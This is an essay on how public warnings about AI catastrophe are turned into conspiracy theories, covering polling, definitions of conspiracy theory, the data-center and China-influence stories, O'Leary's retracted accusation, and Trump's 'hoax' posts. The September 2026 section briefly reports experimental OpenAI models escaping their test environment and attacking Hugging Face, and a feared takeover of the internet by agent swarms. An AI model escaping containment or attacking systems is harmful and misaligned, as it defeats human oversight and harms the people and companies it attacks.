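# Keeping warnings about AI catastrophe from being absorbed into conspiracy narratives

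## What does it mean for an AI warning to become part of a conspiracy theory?

A catastrophe warning is a public claim that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Scientists, campaigners and the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems make such claims. Many people who hear a warning believe it, doubt it or forget it, but some fit it into a story about powerful people secretly planning harm. A warning is absorbed when it becomes part of a conspiracy theory in this way. An absorbed warning may reach a very large audience, but it no longer helps anyone examine or reduce the danger.

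On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no mechanism, date or accusation against anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

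Campaigners go further. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky and presented its argument at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey conducted around that event. By that autumn, leaders of frontier AI companies wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump opposed one because China might gain an advantage, the Associated Press reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

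### How many people share the worry

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. It takes little concern to be included in that total, because the question asks only about what "could potentially" happen and "somewhat concerned" is enough. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the answers to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems right, but it is a much weaker belief than thinking extinction is likely.

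Roser also compared five American surveys, all using random samples, to see how much wording affects such results. Wording changed the percentages but not the overall direction of opinion. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and those more concerned than excited about AI still outnumbered those more excited by 52% to 9%. In Pew's yearly figures, the concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose sharply to 52% in 2023, and has hardly changed since.

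Concern about AI has become more politically divided. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, as YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a similar gap on pace for the polling centre AP-NORC. Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too quickly, but the share is 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. A fear that is more common on one side of politics is probably easier for the other side to treat as a political manoeuvre.

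None of this applies straightforwardly to other countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries.

Two other Quinnipiac results matter more than the 73% for whether AI warnings get absorbed into conspiracy theories. Asked to choose, 52% of people said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. And 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none). So a typical American listener already worries more about people than about AI agents, and already distrusts the people running AI companies. Neither attitude is a conspiracy theory, and both could be sensible, but they give a story with human villains an initial advantage over one about software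 that nobody can control.

### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a secret plan by a powerful group with harmful aims. It may be true or false.

Scholars disagree about what defines a conspiracy theory. Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026) analysed 107 published definitions in *How conspiracy theories are defined*. They found intention in 84% of them, a coalition of several actors in 75% and secrecy in 72%, but power in only 41% and malevolence in 36%. A definition that requires a powerful group and a harmful aim is therefore stricter than many published ones. There is a good reason to be strict with AI, because intention, coalition and secrecy alone would make every company with an unannounced product count as a conspiracy. Benjamin Dow, who studies conspiracy beliefs at Southern Methodist University, uses the stricter definition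 in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip*, and adds that organisations really do coordinate in secret and mislead the public.

Philosophers disagree about whether the term "conspiracy theory" should imply falsehood. Guy Fawkes and a few others secretly plotted to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and reporters uncovered a real conspiracy in Watergate. On a neutral definition, the standard history of either affair is a proven conspiracy theory. Cassam (2023), in *Conspiracy Theories*, thinks this misses what people mean by the phrase, because it makes conspiracy theorists of both the official commission that blamed al-Qaeda for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the people who call the attacks an inside job. Cassam favours a critical definition, under which conspiracy theories are typically speculative, amateurish and "self-sealing", meaning that believers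 reinterpret any evidence against the theory as the conspirators' own work.

Cassam has a point about ordinary usage, but the neutral definition is preferable here. Some allegations against AI companies may turn out to be correct, and a term that presumes they are false would prejudge them. Self-sealing is still worth watching for, as a sign that a theory's believers no longer let evidence change their minds.

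A *conspiracy belief* is one person's acceptance of a particular theory, while a *conspiracy mentality* is a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Psychologists measure the two separately. In the eight studies behind *Emotional pathways linking relative deprivation experiences to conspiracy beliefs*, participants rated from 0 to 10 how sure they were of general statements, such as that "many very important things happen in the world" without the public ever hearing of them. They then rated specific theories on topics such as the war in Ukraine and climate change. The two measures are loosely related. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, a study of Covid-19 theories, argues that circumstances can lead someone with a weak conspiracy mentality to accept a particular theory. It cites research in which people whom the pandemic had hit harder economically believed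 more of the theories about it. Someone can likewise believe that AI companies are hiding a plan without believing that the moon landing was faked.

That person doesn't necessarily reason badly, either. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024) point out that most studies in the field test belief in factually dubious theories, so findings about "conspiracy believers" may be about people who'll agree with anything. Their laboratory has linked cognitive skill and thinking style to belief in extremely implausible theories, but found no such link for plausible ones. Suspicions about AI companies range from plausible to absurd, and the familiar picture of the conspiracy believer as a poor reasoner fits only people who hold the absurd ones.

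Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot escaped onto the open internet last year has made a factual error. The belief becomes a conspiracy theory only when that person adds that somebody let it out on purpose and is keeping quiet about it.

### One sentence, changed a piece at a time

Some version of the following sentence appears in a great many catastrophe warnings. Each line after it changes one element.

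1. Companies are building systems they may be unable to control.
2. Companies are building systems that they *intend* to be beyond anyone's control. (An accident has become an intention.)
3. Companies are building systems that they intend to be beyond anyone's control, and *their public arguments about safety are a cover*. (An open dispute has become a secret.)
4. *One group behind all the companies* is building systems that it intends to be beyond anyone's control, and the public arguments about safety are a cover. (Many competing actors have become one.)

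Line 1 is a technical claim that people can debate using technical evidence, while line 4 is a complete conspiracy theory.

Moving from line 1 to line 2 is easier than it looks, because recklessness lies between accident and intention. The chief executives who signed the 2023 statement endorsed the view that AI carries a risk of extinction, and they went on building it. "They know it could kill us and they carry on" is a harsh description of that conduct, but it is consistent with the public record. "They carry on because it could kill us" uses nearly the same words but adds a motive that the record does not support.

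Line 2 still isn't a conspiracy theory, because a company that announced such an aim would be an open enemy of the public. Line 3 adds secrecy, so a believer now sees safety papers, testimony and quarrels between researchers as camouflage, and the theory can become self-sealing in Cassam's sense.

Line 4 removes competition, which was a large part of why line 1 was worrying. Firms racing one another can produce a disaster that none of them wants, since each may fear that slowing down alone would only give someone else the lead. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* quotes a definition by Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, in which conspiracy theories ascribe agency to individuals and groups "rather than impersonal or systemic forces". A race is a systemic force, but line 4 treats it as staged.

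To see which change matters most, we can go back to line 1 and make each one alone. If only secrecy changes, the claim is that companies conceal how poorly they control their systems. That is an alleged cover-up, which documents or a whistleblower could confirm, and Dow counts the suspicion that companies withhold information as a reasonable concern. Several executives agreeing to hide a grave danger would come close to a full conspiracy, however, so the distinction is not sharp. If only the number of actors changes, the result is a monopoly or a joint project, with the usual objections to those. If only intention changes, the result is an open threat.

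Intention, though, tends to imply the other two. People who planned mass harm would have to hide it, and rivals who were all hiding the same aim would look like accomplices. But secrecy and mergers aren't evidence of murderous intent, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons for both. So the step from accident to intention matters most in turning a warning into a conspiracy theory. The tally by Nefes and colleagues is consistent with this, although they counted definitions in which somebody brings the outcome about deliberately, whether or not the purpose is wicked. That distinction doesn't matter when the outcome is human extinction, since causing it deliberately would be wicked.

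People don't necessarily follow this logical ranking in order. Someone might discover a real secret first and supply the motive later.

### Proof of a plot, or the plot itself

Conspiracy theories can absorb a warning about AI catastrophe in two ways. Some listeners take the warning as proof of a plot, reasoning that the danger is real and experts have admitted it, so somebody must want it. Others believe the danger is invented and the warning itself is the plot, meant to frighten the public for gain.

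Dow gives an example of each. One is the belief that companies are developing AI to eliminate jobs and make citizens depend on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). This belief is about work rather than extinction, but it also takes a real worry and adds a planner. The other is Trump's claim that warnings about rogue AI are a "hoax" and that efforts to restrict AI and data centres are a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Dow notes that Trump offered no evidence of such a plot.

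Listeners who take a warning as proof of a plot and those who take it as a hoax disagree with each other about AI at least as much as they disagree with the person who gave the warning, so a reply that suits one group may be useless to the other. The first group already accepts the danger. Their dispute with the speaker is about who wants it, which more evidence of danger doesn't address. Listeners who suspect a hoax reject the danger and will tend to treat new evidence from the same speakers as more of the hoax.

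People can explain AI warnings in unflattering ways without making them part of a conspiracy theory. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the chains of reasoning that speakers offer about AI risk. One speaker attributes talk of existential risk to male status anxiety, and two trace the public's fear to fiction and culture. All three think the fear has the wrong causes, but none alleges a secret plan. Similarly, the complaint that a company profits from making its product sound dangerously powerful is a claim about incentives. It becomes a conspiracy theory when someone adds that the companies agreed in private to invent the danger.

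### Why AI lends itself to both

Few firms build the most advanced AI systems, so a conspiracy theorist has a short list of suspects. In RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung observed that belief in a conspiracy requires conspirators, and that large technology companies and the government agencies using their products easily fill that role. The heads of three such companies signed the 2023 statement, a single sentence about extinction. Listeners can treat that as a joint confession or a coordinated hoax, depending on what they already suspect. Meta's absence from the signatories counts against the idea that a single group runs the whole industry.

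The systems are also opaque. Yeung expected conspiracy theories to fill the gap in people's understanding of how a model arrives at its answers. An outsider who reads about a model behaving badly can't easily check whether the behavior was accidental or deliberate, or whether the danger exists at all.

Experts also disagree with one another, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) connects their disagreement to the public's own conflicted attitudes. Some of this disagreement appears in the free responses in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for one's probability of catastrophe). One respondent thought the pressing current risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another dismissed the forecasts in the survey's reading material as crude extrapolation. These are ordinary professional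 opinions, but they allow a believer in either kind of plot to find an expert to quote.

The most unusual condition is that the people building AI also issue the warnings. With most hazards, one group makes the thing and another raises the alarm. Here a listener has to work out why anyone would build something they say might kill everyone. One reasonable explanation is that a rival or a foreign power would build it anyway, perhaps less carefully, but that is harder to explain and depends on trusting speakers whom three-quarters of Americans don't trust. Two other explanations are simpler. A listener can conclude that the builders want the harm and are confessing to it, or that they don't believe their own warnings and have some other motive for issuing them.

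## Which conspiracy stories have formed around AI warnings, and what have they led to?

By the summer of 2026, writers, broadcasters and politicians had turned both of those explanations into full stories. Most of the stories start from something true, often an AI company's statement about itself, and the storyteller then adds the claim that someone planned what happened.

### Stories in which somebody wants the disaster

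*The Death Centers* (2026) is an especially complete example. It appeared on Natural News, a website run by Mike Adams, a broadcaster who calls himself the Health Ranger. The article summarises a book about data centers, the warehouses full of computers on which companies train and run AI. The book claims that the companies building the biggest ones are "gestating a superintelligence designed to replace humanity" rather than meeting consumer demand, and that they use simulations of whole populations to rehearse ways of making real people comply. The site's editors filed the piece under 5G and tagged it "depopulation", "extermination" and "Project Blue Beam" (a theory from the 1990s that governments will fake a religious apparition in the sky to bring in a world religion).

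Much of this is close to the truth. Companies are building enormous data centers. OpenAI and Meta openly say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and people who warn of catastrophe say such a system could replace humanity. The word "designed" turns that warning into a plot. The claim about consumer demand adds secrecy, and it's the weakest part because AI companies sell access to these machines to a great many customers.

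The theory that Dow described, in which companies destroy jobs to make people depend on a state income, draws on two facts that can look like parts of one plan. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Altman had helped pay for a trial in which about 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Someone who honestly expected machines to take people's jobs would also want to know how people could live without wages, so the trial fits an innocent explanation just as well. The two men also run rival companies, which is a reason to doubt that they are working together.

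In religious versions of these stories, the planner may be non-human. Elon Musk supplied an image for this in 2014 when he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a metaphor for losing control. The novelist Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, took the idea more literally in his essay *AI Demonic* (2023), where he wondered whether something non-human was using the engineers to bring itself into the world. His version has the engineers being used without knowing it, and becomes a conspiracy theory only if someone adds that they know whom they are working for. Technical evidence can do little to change a believer's mind, because a believer can interpret an AI system's good behavior as deception.

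### Stories in which the warning is the scheme

Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm, or a Scheme for Control?*, asked whether more than a decade of extinction warnings was "an excuse for global control". The piece appeared in The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group that has warned of a plot for world government since the Cold War. Many people who warn about AI do want governments to act together, and Altman had asked for American help with "international coordination" that same weekend. People can reasonably worry about the powers inspectors would need to enforce an international limit on AI, even if the danger is real.

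Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, told the religious version of this story in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The Washington Post and The Guardian obtained recordings. Thiel argued that this century's Antichrist would be an enemy of science who wins power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising to prevent it, and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as people of that type. People who share this fear can also cite a real paper. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future technologies might be so destructive that only extensive surveillance and stronger global governance could prevent disaster.

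Thiel's version is harder to answer than the claim that the warnings are a hoax. A hoax would require Yudkowsky to be lying, and his decades of consistent writing count against that. In Thiel's version, a person can serve the Antichrist without knowing it, so evidence that Yudkowsky is sincere doesn't count against it.

Another conspiracy story is the "psyop", military shorthand for a psychological operation, a campaign to change what an opponent believes or feels. In *To Silicon Valley, anything could be a ‘psyop’*, Kaur traces the word from American army manuals to the anonymous message board 4chan and then to Fox News. The political scientist Justin Bonest Phillips found that its online use jumped around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. In August 2026 Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that "the datacenter discourse is a documented psyop and they're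 winning". He attached a flow chart, based on a cryptocurrency lobby's reports, that showed the Chinese government and its state media spreading messages against AI.

Tan's post names a culprit, but many people who use the word don't. William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at RAND, told Kaur that it has become shorthand for "information I don't trust". Used that way, the word lets a speaker suggest a plot without describing one, but it isn't a conspiracy theory, because the speaker specifies neither a group nor a plan.

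### The claim that China is behind the opposition

Most of the people accused of working for China in 2026 were opposing data centers over water, electricity bills and noise, not warning about extinction. But the accusation reached AI safety early on. Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, wrote one of the reports that popularised it. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) traces Lyman's interest in the subject to a public conversation in April, in which Senator Bernie Sanders and four experts, two of them from China, discussed the need for countries to cooperate on AI safety. "It was such an obvious psyop," Lyman said. The participants had appeared openly, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told WIRED that American and Chinese experts had held such talks before.

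The theory then spread quickly among people with money in AI. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* quotes the fund manager Gavin Baker, who said on the technology podcast All-In that there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. It also quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who blamed "foreign-sourced dark money". The Daily Wire's *The Foreign Influence Operation Telling Americans To Hate Data Centers* tells readers to be "wary of who is pushing negative messages about AI and data centers". In early June the chairman of the House energy committee sent a letter asking for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence. One of the three recipients was David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and a regular host of All-In.

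Foreign accounts really do post against data centers. The evidence for that is good:

- OpenAI banned a cluster of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts about electricity demand and rising bills. The company thought a private firm working for provincial governments ran them.
- The social network X reported in August that about 200 suspected Chinese accounts had joined the argument, as Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes. X had identified 200,000 accounts in all, so roughly one in a thousand was posting about this.
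- A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, warned repeatedly about data centers in Indiana. Its owners were in Bangladesh, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026).

None of this shows that China created the opposition or paid for it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that there was no sign the operators had succeeded. OpenAI depends on data centers and would benefit if people thought the opposition came from abroad, so its finding that the campaign had little effect deserves some weight. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence at Clemson University, couldn't rule out secret payments but told NPR "we haven't found much". Whoever runs Indiana Life from Bangladesh could be earning money from angry American readers without any help from Beijing.

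The security firm Alethea made the most detailed case for foreign involvement, with examples from Russia, China and Iran. Richards (2026) reviewed these examples in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* and accepted that they were real, but found that nearly all were foreign outlets translating or reposting American journalists' work. Pro-Russian accounts, for instance, had shared thermal images of data centers that the American broadcaster PBS had already aired. Alethea had warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition", but when Richards asked about consequences, the company answered that "the analysis does not attempt to measure impact".

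Opposition to data centers is also widespread. If foreign accounts were the main cause, one would expect it to be concentrated among people who see a lot of their posts. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points from February and March, so months of accusations about China hadn't reduced the opposition. Politicians of both parties have backed moratoriums.

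### Kevin O'Leary's "cells"

One of these accusations was specific enough for people to check. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show Shark Tank, wanted to build Stratos, a 40,000-acre data center complex near the Great Salt Lake in Utah. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money*, and the complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. O’Leary* (2026) give the sequence:

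- On 4 May, county commissioners walked out of a packed meeting where protesters were shouting "Shame!", and voted remotely to let the project go ahead.
- On 11 May, O'Leary told Fox Business that data scientists working for him had found two Chinese "cells" in Utah. He named a non-profit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and called them "proxies for the Chinese government". Both denied it.
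- By 3 June he had repeated the charge in at least ten media appearances. He called the evidence irrefutable and said he had given it to the authorities.
- On 5 June, the accused sent him a legal demand.
- On 25 June, O'Leary posted that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the two organisations or three people he had named.
- On 15 July, the two organisations and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation.

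The complaint gives one side's account, and O'Leary's lawyer calls the lawsuit a "cash grab", but the important facts have other sources. O'Leary published the withdrawal himself and confirmed to FOX 13 News that he had received a demand letter first. The Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo read out a correction on 26 June, which Media Matters (2026) transcribed. NPR reporters had also looked up the Alliance's tax filings, which showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years. That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's claim, as the Alliance reports it, that China was sending the group millions of dollars.

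By then other people had passed the story on. Todd Weiler, a Utah state senator, asked followers on 6 June why the Alliance was "being partially funded with Chinese money". After the withdrawal Weiler wrote, "Oops. I was duped." The plaintiffs say that O'Leary's followers harassed them, that clients left Elevate Strategies, and that possible donors assumed the Alliance didn't need the money. They also say that clips of the interviews were still circulating when they sued.

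O'Leary dropped his accusation against the five names but kept the theory. He told FOX 13 News that he still believed China was spreading misinformation about data centers and that the issue was "everywhere in America". A tax return can show that an accusation against a named charity is wrong, but no document could settle the broader claim. Banta (2026) reports, in *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as fact*, that his lawyers and Fox's have since argued that the remarks were protected speech, though Weiler had taken them as fact. In October Taylor Knuth, a former director of the Alliance whom O'Leary had also named, filed a second suit, Huntsman (2026) reports in *Another Utah Resident Sues Kevin O'Leary*.

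### September 2026

Until September, most people who alleged a plot were talking about data centers. Within a week, catastrophe warnings themselves had become the main target.

In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from their secure test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a series of posts that drew 173 million views in less than three weeks. News coverage of AI risk surged. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack, and feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman and Musk supported his call.

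Trump answered at once. On Sunday, in Ireland, he called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force. On Monday, he wrote six posts on his network, Truth Social. He wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) and *'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026) report his reasons, which vary considerably in quality.

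Trump began by questioning motive, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." This is a fair question. The leaders may be frightened, or they may expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more than themselves. The second would be regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Trump didn't choose an answer, so his readers could supply a sinister one.

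He also compared the warnings to climate science, the investigation into his links with Russia and his two impeachments. This is an argument about who can be trusted, not about AI, and it will persuade people who already believe that those were hoaxes.

The argument about China was that America would lose its lead if it slowed down, so "the only one that is happy about it is China". Even if America would lose its lead, it doesn't follow that anyone is conspiring, because a policy can benefit a rival that had no part in it. China's government wasn't simply happy, either, since its minister of state security had warned the day before that AI endangered China's security, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

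Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. This is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". The most charitable reading is that he thinks, as many experts do, that AI can do harm but can't take over the world. In that case the people he was attacking would only be mistaken, but he called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

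Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, also gave him partial support. Trump phoned Huang during a podcast interview that day, and the two agreed that people were being too alarmist.

### Who spread the backlash

Posts attacking AI safety groups multiplied in the same weeks. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on the newsletter Model Republic, tried to find out who was writing them. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good with given resources, and its donors fund much AI safety work. Other posts tied AI safety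 to the "woke left" or criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine lines of attack became much more common after Coxon resigned.

Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and political groups that the AI industry funds. In Johnston's view, the critics were running the same kind of well-funded campaign to shape opinion that they accused safety groups of running.

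Johnston founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to act more safely, so he belongs to the side under attack. But he admits that safety groups are well funded and that powerful interest groups on any side deserve skepticism.

A bigger problem is that Johnston searched for words that went with the attacks and then followed the accounts that used them, so the 10,000 posts can't be used to estimate how common such attacks were among all posts about AI. A fair test would also have collected posts defending AI safety in the same way. Those presumably rose after 8 September too, since a resignation with 173 million views would prompt posts from both sides. For the same reason, a sudden rise on one side doesn't show that anyone coordinated it. The 10,000 posts also shouldn't all be counted as conspiracy posts, because another of the nine lines was that existing liability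 law makes new regulation unnecessary, which is an ordinary policy argument.

The evidence does support the more modest finding that people with money or jobs at stake posted many of the attacks. Their affiliations are public, so readers can check this account by account. Making the same kind of charge against the safety groups would require separate evidence.

Johnston also found heavy posting from people without known industry ties, including Mike Adams. Adams owns the website that describes data centers as a plan to exterminate humanity, yet he also attacked people who warn that AI might do that. A believer can hold both views by deciding that the danger is real and that anyone offering to regulate it is part of the plan.

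### Withdrawal from politics

No good experiment has tested how conspiracy stories about AI affect the people who accept them, so the best evidence comes from conspiracy stories on other subjects.

*The social consequences of conspiracism* (Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas, 2014) reports two experiments. In one, participants read arguments either for or against conspiracy theories about governments, such as the theory that officials had a hand in the death of Princess Diana. Those who read the arguments in favour were less inclined to vote or take part in politics in other ways. In the other, people who read the case that climate change is a hoax were less willing to reduce their carbon footprint than either those who read a rebuttal or those who read nothing on the subject.

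Jolley and Douglas also found that people felt more powerless after reading about government plots, and that this feeling statistically accounted for their weaker interest in politics. In the climate experiment, powerlessness, uncertainty and disillusionment all helped explain the effect.

The climate experiment is the closer match for AI, since a president has now called both dangers hoaxes. If the result carries over, people who read that AI warnings are a scheme would become less willing to support precautions. The result on politics is more troubling because it might apply equally to people who think the danger is real and planned. They have good reason to act, but if they believe governments and companies are colluding, writing to a legislator seems pointless.

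These experiments can tell us only so much, because Jolley and Douglas measured what people intended to do just after reading a short text, not whether they later voted. In Utah, people had plenty of reason to suspect that powerful interests were ignoring them, yet they filled public meetings. In the June primaries they voted out two of the commissioners who had approved Stratos, along with the president of the state senate. Suspicion that has a local target and an upcoming election may affect political participation quite differently from a theory about hidden rulers.

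### Violence

The best-known technology conspiracy theory to lead to attacks claimed that the new 5G mobile phone network caused Covid-19 or helped it spread, and that the authorities were hiding this. The theory took off in early 2020. That spring, arsonists in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts, and members of the public abused and threatened telecoms engineers, many of whom weren't working on 5G.

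Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain for *Pylons ablaze* (2020). Those who believed 5G conspiracy theories more strongly were angrier, and angrier people were more likely to think attacks on masts were justified and to say they might do something similar. These links were strongest among people who scored high on paranoia. Jolley and Paterson also found a similar pattern for conspiracy mentality and violence in general, so it was not specific to 5G.

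This survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show that the belief came first. People who were already angry may have gone looking for something to blame. It also measured attitudes, and far more people agree that burning a mast is justified than actually burn one. Still, the sequence from belief to anger to approval of violence is plausible, because a plot, unlike an accident, gives people someone to attack and often exposed equipment as well, such as phone masts and data centers.

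The attack on Sam Altman's home could easily seem to fit the same pattern. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Police say the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Officers arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman.

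The evidence about motive comes from a document that officers found on him. According to the criminal complaint, quoted in Newsday (2026), the document opposed AI and "the executives of various AI companies" and discussed AI's purported risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Fortune (2026) quotes the same phrase from the court papers.

The quoted passages express a belief that AI will kill everyone and hostility to the people building it, but they contain no claim that the executives want that outcome or are hiding a plan. Moreno-Gama may have believed something of the kind, but the passages fit just as well with the view that the executives are reckless, which many ordinary campaigners hold. If the charges are true, he turned to violence over the danger described in catastrophe warnings, and no conspiracy theory is needed to explain it. People who issue such warnings can't blame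 every attack on those who distort the warnings.

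## When is suspicion of the people giving the warnings justified?

O'Leary's accusation did not hold up when people checked it, but other suspicions about AI companies have proved correct. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed weren't allowed to mention the promise. These terms secretly discouraged the people who knew most about OpenAI's work from describing its faults. After reporters published the terms, Altman apologised and the company began releasing former staff from them.

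Anyone who alleged this in 2023 without the documents would have sounded like a conspiracy theorist. So sounding like a conspiracy theory isn't enough reason to reject a claim, and philosophers disagree about what would be enough.

### Judging a theory by its evidence

In 1999, the philosopher Brian Keeley argued that a conspiracy theory deserves suspicion when people have investigated it for a long time without finding evidence for it and its supporters still believe it. The supporters have to explain why each investigation failed, and they usually say the investigators were part of the plot. The supposed plot grows from one agency to the police, the courts and the press, until believers distrust nearly every institution they learn from. Keeley's main example was the claim that a federal agency was involved in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

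In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) accepts this as a warning sign but doubts that it can show a theory to be false. Keeley was writing only four years after the bombing, and many journalists probably thought the first Watergate stories were poorly evidenced too. Dentith is a "particularist", someone who thinks each conspiracy theory should be judged on the evidence for it. On this view, warning signs justify a weak suspicion, which helps busy people decide what to look into first, but a strong suspicion is justified only after somebody has investigated the theory.

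Dentith illustrates this with climate scientists, whom people have often falsely accused of fraud. Those scientists could still, out of desperation, secretly agree to exaggerate. An accusation made after that would look just like the old false ones, but it would be true. The same goes for AI researchers. Someone who thinks extinction is likely has a motive to overstate the evidence for it, which is a good reason to check that evidence.

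Cassam, on the other side of this dispute, argues that many conspiracy theories are political propaganda, whose function is to advance a cause whether or not they are true. This fits some of the events of 2026 well, since O'Leary wanted to build a data center and his story about Chinese money served that goal. But propagandists also use true claims when they can, so Cassam's account is more useful for explaining why a story is spreading than for judging whether it is correct.

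Dentith's view is the more useful one for AI, because the allegations differ so much in quality. Between them, these philosophers suggest three questions to ask about any alleged plot:

- Does any of the evidence come from outside the circle of people promoting the theory, for instance from a document, a tax filing or a defector?
- How many people would have to stay silent, and what could one of them gain by talking? Dentith takes this from Charles Pigden, who thought a theory suspect if the plotters could defect cheaply and profitably and none had.
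- When contrary evidence appears, do supporters revise the theory, or do they add whoever produced the evidence to the list of plotters?

The allegation about OpenAI's exit terms does well on all of these. Documents supported it, and the company confirmed them. The case also shows why silence can mislead. The terms made it expensive for former staff to talk, so their silence before May 2024 was weaker evidence than it seemed that they had nothing to tell.

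### The chance that a secret leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group could keep a secret. For a plot with a constant number of members, his formula is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people who know the secret, p is the chance that each of them reveals it in a given year (deliberately or by accident), and t is the number of years. (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one doesn't. Grimes uses the bracket as a yearly rate of leaks and assumes that leaks happen independently. L is the chance that the secret has come out within t years.

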